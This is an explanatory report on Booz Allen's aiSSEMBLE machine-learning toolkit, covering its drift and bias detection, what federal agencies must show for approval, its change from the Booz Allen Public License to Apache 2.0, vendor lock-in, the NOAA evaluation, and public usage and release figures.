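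aiSSEMBLE includes code for drift detection, but an outside team would have to learn it by reading the source. The team would also have to choose what counts as normal data, how much change to allow and what to do after an alert. The Python client's title refers to "data drift", a change in the data that a model receives. Such a change may be harmless, and a model can lose accuracy without one. To measure accuracy, the team has to compare predictions with what happened, such as whether the pump failed.

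There is much less evidence for bias detection. *Bias Detection*, from Booz Allen's manual for version 1.7.0, states that bias detection "can be easily plugged into aiSSEMBLE" and again refers readers to the team. The dictionary has a field for a bias policy, but none of the 20 most popular modules on MvnRepository is for bias detection. A less popular module could exist, or Booz Allen could supply one to clients privately. Until an agency sees a working example, it should assume that the feature only lets it connect its own test.

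A policy on a data field might show that a training set has few claims from rural veterans, but it can't show whether the model wrongly rejects their claims more often. That requires testing the model's decisions for each group.

### What federal agencies have to show

Before deciding whether to grant a system an authority to operate, an agency selects security controls, mostly from NIST's standard catalogue, and documents how the system meets them. An assessor then tests the controls. The decision applies only to that system in that setting, so a project can't inherit approval from another that used the same toolkit.

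In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced its 2024 rules on agencies' use of AI and set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Roughly, this means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A model that helps decide benefit claims could qualify, while one that schedules routine pump inspections might not.

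| What the agency has to show | What aiSSEMBLE can contribute | What the agency still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control over access | Links to a policy decision point | Rules, accurate staff records and regular reviews |
| Protection of sensitive data | Encryption of chosen fields | Validated cryptography and safe storage of keys |
| Repair of security flaws | Updated libraries in new releases | Timely upgrades and scans of the whole system |
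| An audit trail | Lineage events | Storage, and logs of what users did |
| Testing before use | Places for test code and records of results | A test plan, realistic data and people to judge the results |
| An AI impact assessment | Facts about data sources and models | Judgement about benefits, harms and alternatives |
| Monitoring during use | Drift detection code | Thresholds, real outcomes and staff to respond |
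| Human oversight and appeals | No specific feature | Trained staff and a way for people to challenge decisions |

aiSSEMBLE does more for the first four rows, which are mainly about security, than for the last four, which come from the memorandum. Lineage could save an assessor a lot of time, since the alternative is often to interview engineers and search through old files. The last four depend mostly on judgement. Software can record that a model was wrong for 8 percent of claims, but officials have to decide whether that is acceptable and who bears the consequences of the errors.

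NIST also asks for more than records in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In its guidance on measuring risk, it asks what testing an organisation has done to find errors and limitations, including "adversarial and stress testing". In an adversarial test, people try to make the system fail, for instance by altering an image so that a model misidentifies it. aiSSEMBLE could run such a test as a pipeline step, but the team would have to supply the attacks and decide which ones matter.

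*AI Assurance*, a paper by Robbins, Eris and colleagues from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends an assurance plan that covers a system's whole life. aiSSEMBLE's records would be useful for such a plan, but somebody still has to write and follow it.

Booz Allen sells much of this work separately. Its *Responsible SI, Quantified* advertises an ethical risk framework, an "ethical X-ray" of a system's architecture and recommendations for reducing the risk. An agency that adopts the free toolkit should not expect it to include those assessments.

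### Language models and agents

The Baseline's governance features suit conventional machine learning, in which a pipeline prepares a table and a model makes predictions from it. The Booz Allen README does not mention language models or agents.

The PyPI page for the newer *aiSSEMBLE Inference (OIP) Client* describes a standard way to send requests to a running model, with ready-made functions for detecting objects in images and summarising text. Booz Allen released version 1.5.0 in February 2026. One summarising example uses BART, a language model from 2019. An add-on uses older algorithms such as TextRank, which selects important sentences from the original text without a language model.

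A team could therefore run a language model with aiSSEMBLE, but the package's listed features include no safeguards for language models. The team would have to add its own records of prompts and answers, checks for invented facts, and tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document change what the model does.

Agents also need limits on the tools they can use and a record of every action. The policy decision point could help limit tool use if each agent had its own identity and every tool checked its requests. Lineage is harder to apply to agents because an agent may pass a result straight to another program without saving a dataset. In a proposal for more explicit lineage, OpenLineage acknowledged that the standard could not express such flows. The newer job facet can name another job as the destination, but a team would still need a separate log to show why the agent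 acted and who approved the action.

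## How open is aiSSEMBLE, and who uses it?

Booz Allen called aiSSEMBLE Baseline open source when it released the software in April 2024. Anyone could download and read the code, but the firm's own licence, the Booz Allen Public License (BAPL), limited what companies could do with it and barred anyone from selling it without permission. The Baseline has had a standard open-source licence since October 2025. There is little public evidence that anyone outside Booz Allen uses it.

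### What the BAPL allowed

Open-source licences normally give everyone the same rights, but the BAPL set different terms for companies than for governments, universities and other non-profits. Governments and non-profits could use, change and share the code for "the general public good" and for their internal business. A company could use it only within its own business or to provide services to governments and non-profits. For example, a consultancy could use the code to build a pipeline for the Department of Veterans Affairs but not for a bank.

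Anyone who passed on the source code had to do so under the BAPL. A company that passed on a compiled version, which people can run but not easily read, also had to offer the source code for free, but governments and non-profits did not.

Nobody could charge for copies of the software, or for access to it, without the owner's permission, which was awkward for contractors. If a rival of Booz Allen won a fixed-price contract and delivered a system built on aiSSEMBLE, a lawyer could argue that part of the price was a fee for the software, even though the BAPL allowed companies to serve agencies. The rival could have asked Booz Allen for permission, but that would have meant telling a competitor about the job.

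### "Openwashing"

Critics had objected to the licence more than three years before aiSSEMBLE was released. In *Openwashing*, posted to the Military Open Source Software mailing list, Dan Risacher (2020) accused Booz Allen of promoting the ideals of open source with a licence that did not meet them. He suggested renaming the licence the "Systems-Integrator Rent-Seeking License", then asked the other members whether this was uncharitable.

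David A. Wheeler replied that it was "spot-on" and compared the licence with the Open Source Definition, the standard list of criteria from the Open Source Initiative. According to Wheeler, the BAPL failed at least two of them:

- **Free redistribution.** An open-source licence can't stop anyone from selling the software as part of a larger collection. The BAPL required permission.
- **Fields of endeavour.** An open-source licence can't exclude a kind of use, such as use in business. The BAPL did not let companies use the code to serve commercial clients.

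Wheeler also cited the federal government's 2016 source code policy, which defines open-source software as software that anyone can access, use, modify and share. This comparison was perhaps more embarrassing for Booz Allen, because the federal government is its main customer.

Wheeler asked Booz Allen to correct its wording, writing that the licence "requires a fee for further distribution". That was wrong, since anyone could pass on copies for free. But the objection still holds, because the first criterion protects the right to sell. Wheeler hoped that the firm had simply misunderstood the term.

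In the licence's introduction, Booz Allen justifies the BAPL by saying that "collective ingenuity can make the largest impact" when governments, non-profits and companies all have access to the code. An agency could download the Baseline, change it and run it indefinitely without contacting anyone. A company had less freedom, and Booz Allen's argument doesn't address Wheeler's objection to the label "open source". The firm could have used a standard open-source licence. Its GitHub page shows that it had already published other projects under two of them, Apache and MIT.

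### What changed with version 2.0

Booz Allen switched to the Apache License 2.0 with version 2.0 of the Baseline, which MvnRepository (2025) dates to 8 October 2025. The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. People who pass it on have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The difference matters most to companies:

| User | Under the BAPL | Under the Apache licence |
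|---|---|---|
| A federal agency | Could use and change the code, but needed permission to charge another agency for access | Can use it for any purpose and charge for access |
| A rival contractor | Could use it to serve governments and non-profits, with some doubt about paid deliveries; could not use it for commercial clients | Can build it into paid work for any client and keep its own changes private |
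| A start-up selling a hosted version | Needed permission, because customers would be paying for access | Can sell the service without asking, but gets no right to use Booz Allen's trademarks |

The change settles the dispute over the label for version 2.0, but earlier releases came out under the BAPL. MvnRepository (2024) still lists that licence for a September 2024 version of the core Python library. Booz Allen owns the copyright and could also offer the earlier releases under Apache terms, but companies shouldn't assume that it has.

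This is easy to get wrong because the command for new projects in Booz Allen's manual specifies version 1.12.1. A start-up that copied the command in 2026 would have built its product on code it could not sell without permission. Changing the version number before running the command avoids the problem.

The BAPL also remains in the parent build file, a separate package of shared settings for building aiSSEMBLE projects. Sonatype's *aissemble-parent* shows that version 6 still declared it in November 2025, a month after the licence change. The file also configures a tool that can write the BAPL into the headers of source files. The practical risk is small because the file contains build settings and no pipeline code, but a company's licence scanner may flag it. Booz Allen could remove the doubt by publishing a new version.

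Automated listings also give inconsistent licences for some newer packages. For aiSSEMBLE's KServe module, which helps to serve models on Kubernetes, ecosyste.ms' *aissemble-open-inference-protocol-kserve* gives the licence as "GPL-1.0+,OML", while depscope.dev lists "Other/Proprietary License". In both cases, software appears to have misread a licence file. A team should check the file itself before selling anything built on the module.

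### Does an agency avoid lock-in?

In 2024 Booz Allen promised "minimized vendor lock-in". An agency can be locked in by law, if only one supplier is allowed to work on its system, or in practice, if only one supplier knows how.

Under the Apache licence, an agency can legally hire any contractor to run, change or replace its aiSSEMBLE pipelines without Booz Allen's consent. Under the earlier BAPL, the agency's own staff had this freedom, but a replacement contractor would have had to consider the ban on fees. Booz Allen's promise was therefore weaker when the company made it than it is now.

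In practice, a lot depends on what the agency wants to do after Booz Allen leaves. The running system is mostly Spark, Kafka and Kubernetes, which plenty of engineers know. A new contractor could keep the generated code, stop using the generator and edit everything by hand. This would work for a while, but the project would still need Booz Allen's libraries, which somebody would have to patch.

A contractor that wanted to keep generating code would have more tools to learn. Booz Allen's README lists Fermenter, Habushu and Orphedomos (which builds Docker images) as important parts of the framework. Booz Allen's core Java library also depends on Krausening, which manages a program's settings. These tools are free, so the main burden is the time it takes to learn them.

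The group that publishes the software also seems small. PyPI's *Bryan Castle* lists 27 Python packages, nearly all part of the toolkit, under the account of the firm's director of software engineering for aiSSEMBLE. PyPI's *Ryan Ashcraft* lists the same 27 under another account, along with the Python version of Krausening and a Habushu usage example. At least one person therefore publishes both aiSSEMBLE and some of its supporting tools, so an agency that fell out with Booz Allen could not count on finding a separate group of experts maintaining those tools.

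An agency could test how easily it can switch contractors before it needs to. It could pay another contractor to take a copy of the project, add a pipeline and upgrade the project to a new version of the Baseline. If this takes a week, the risk of lock-in is small, but if it takes three months, the open licence is doing little to prevent it.

### The NOAA evaluation

In its 2024 announcement, Booz Allen named one agency that would try aiSSEMBLE, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The firm planned to use the toolkit to take in NOAA's weather data, run several machine learning algorithms on it at once and make it easier to move research into daily operations. It added that NOAA's choice to evaluate aiSSEMBLE was "not a commitment to a future NOAA mission".

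NOAA awarded Booz Allen $825,657 for 12 months of work as part of its Ground Processing Demonstrations, which test new ways to handle satellite operations and data on the ground. This is probably the same project, since both descriptions refer to a Broad Agency Announcement (an open call for research proposals) and concern "data processing and dissemination". But NOAA lists the awards by company, not by product, so the match isn't certain.

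Both notices came before the work was done, so neither includes results. A good result would show that aiSSEMBLE can handle NOAA's data when Booz Allen's own engineers run it, but not that NOAA's staff or another contractor could do the same.

Booz Allen has since won a much larger job at NOAA's National Weather Service. According to FedScoop's *National Weather Service taps Accenture, Booz Allen for data system modernization*, the firm will build a central cloud repository called CIRRUS for data from the agency and its partners. The contract was signed in February 2026 and appears to be worth roughly $281 million. It shouldn't be read as the outcome of the evaluation, because the earlier award came from NOAA's satellite service and had a different purpose, and the firm could have won the new contract without aiSSEMBLE.

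The 2024 announcement cites "nearly 200" Booz Allen AI projects, including three of the Defense Department's largest AI contracts, but doesn't say how many used aiSSEMBLE. The number could be large, since the firm calls the toolkit the core of its AI business, or small, if most teams borrowed the method and wrote their own code.

### What the public figures show

Open-source projects leave traces that outsiders can count. For aiSSEMBLE they are faint.

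In November 2024, six months after the release, the Baseline had 34 stars (roughly bookmarks) and 8 forks (copies people make to change the code) on Booz Allen's GitHub page. One of the firm's older projects, an add-on for the build tool Jenkins, had 72 stars and 80 forks. By June 2026 the Baseline had 17 forks, about double the earlier figure but still low for a toolkit that Booz Allen offers to the whole federal government.

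The download figures look better, but they don't measure the number of users, because many projects download their libraries again each time they run a clean build. ecosyste.ms' *aissemble-foundation-core-python* recorded 1,704 downloads of the core Python library in one month in spring 2025. A project that runs ten clean builds a day would download the library 210 times in a month of 21 working days, so eight such projects, possibly all Booz Allen's, could produce nearly the whole total.

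Some downloads come from automated services rather than users. One such service, piwheels, prepares Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Its software looked up the core library on 26 September 2025, the day Booz Allen published a test version (piwheels, 2025). Other services automatically copy or scan new packages. Booz Allen had also released two versions in March 2025, shortly before ecosyste.ms took its count, and those releases probably raised the figure.

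Download counts can also miss users. A defence project on a closed network might download a library once, store it on an internal server and share it with a hundred engineers. Booz Allen does a lot of classified work, so aiSSEMBLE could be heavily used inside government without this showing in the public figures.

The number of packages that depend on aiSSEMBLE is a better sign of whether outsiders are building on it. MvnRepository counted 17 that used the core Java library in November 2025, at least six of them Booz Allen's own modules, and still counted 17 in May 2026. The count would not include an agency's private project, but an active outside community would normally have published at least a few add-ons, which would have raised the total.

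There is no public count of outside contributors. Booz Allen's release notes credit developers by GitHub username, without giving their employers. The package records list the developer as the "aiSSEMBLE Baseline Community", but with Booz Allen Hamilton as its organisation and a company email address. Outsiders may well have contributed, particularly subcontractors on the firm's projects, but the records don't identify any.

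### How often new versions come out

Booz Allen claims in the README that it releases aiSSEMBLE "about once a month" and intends to move to about twice a month. The claim was fair for the first year. piwheels lists 14 full releases of the *aissemble-foundation-core-python* package between June 2024 and March 2025, not counting test versions. Eight were small follow-ups, such as 1.9.1, released the same day as 1.9.0. The other six, from 1.7 to 1.12, came out a little under two months apart on average.

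Releases then slowed. Version 1.12.1 came out on 13 March 2025, and version 2.0 followed almost seven months later, on 8 October. Booz Allen published six test versions of a planned 1.13 in late September but then released 2.0 instead.

The core doesn't seem to have changed since version 2.0.0. PyPI still listed that as the latest version of *aiSSEMBLE™ Foundation Core Python* in April 2026, and the core Java library was at the same version in June, eight months after the release. Booz Allen could have released something since June, or changed the code on GitHub without packaging it. But by June, the claim of roughly monthly releases had been out of date for more than a year.

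A slow schedule isn't necessarily bad, since each upgrade takes users time and mature software needs fewer changes. The main worry is security, because developers keep finding and fixing flaws in the outside libraries that the Baseline uses. MvnRepository shows newer versions of seven of the ten libraries that one of the Baseline's messaging modules needs to run. A newer version doesn't always fix a flaw, but somebody has to check, and if Booz Allen doesn't publish an update, each team has to do this itself.

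### The newer packages

Some of the work has moved to packages for running finished models. In August 2025 Booz Allen began publishing modules for the Open Inference Protocol, a shared format for requests to a model. The format lets a team replace one model server with another without rewriting every program that uses it. Version 1.1.0 of one module was released on 8 October, the same day as Baseline 2.0, and was still the latest version listed in June 2026 (PyPI, 2025).

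Booz Allen continued this work under another name. PyPI's *aiSSEMBLE Open Inference Protocol (OIP) Client* describes a test version of 1.5.0 in almost the same words used for the aiSSEMBLE Inference client, so the firm probably renamed the client just before release. The finished version came out on 4 February 2026 (PyPI, 2026), four months after the last known release of the Baseline.

The new packages should be easier for data scientists to adopt, because they install with Python's usual tools and don't need Maven or Fermenter. PyPI's *aiSSEMBLE Inference Deploy* describes an Apache-licensed tool that looks in a folder of models and writes the files needed to run them on a laptop, in Docker or on Kubernetes. A team types a single command and names the target.

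It should also reduce lock-in, because the files are in standard formats that a team can keep using if it abandons the tool. Other organisations can write their own add-ons for platforms that Booz Allen doesn't cover, such as a closed network with its own store of software. Booz Allen advertises that users can rerun the tool and keep their own changes to the files, but this feature may be incomplete, because the company describes the records needed to merge changes as being for "future" use. Until that is clear, it is safer for a team to save its edits before rerunning the command.

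These packages don't replace the Baseline, because they don't process data or train models. A team could use them alone, or use them to serve a model it trained in an aiSSEMBLE pipeline.

The Open Inference Protocol modules had few users at first. In December 2025, ecosyste.ms counted 27 downloads of the KServe module in the previous month and 20 of a sister module, *aissemble-open-inference-protocol-grpc*. Their shared GitHub project had no stars or forks. By May 2026, the KServe module had 34 downloads a week, according to depscope.dev, few enough that automated services could account for most of them.
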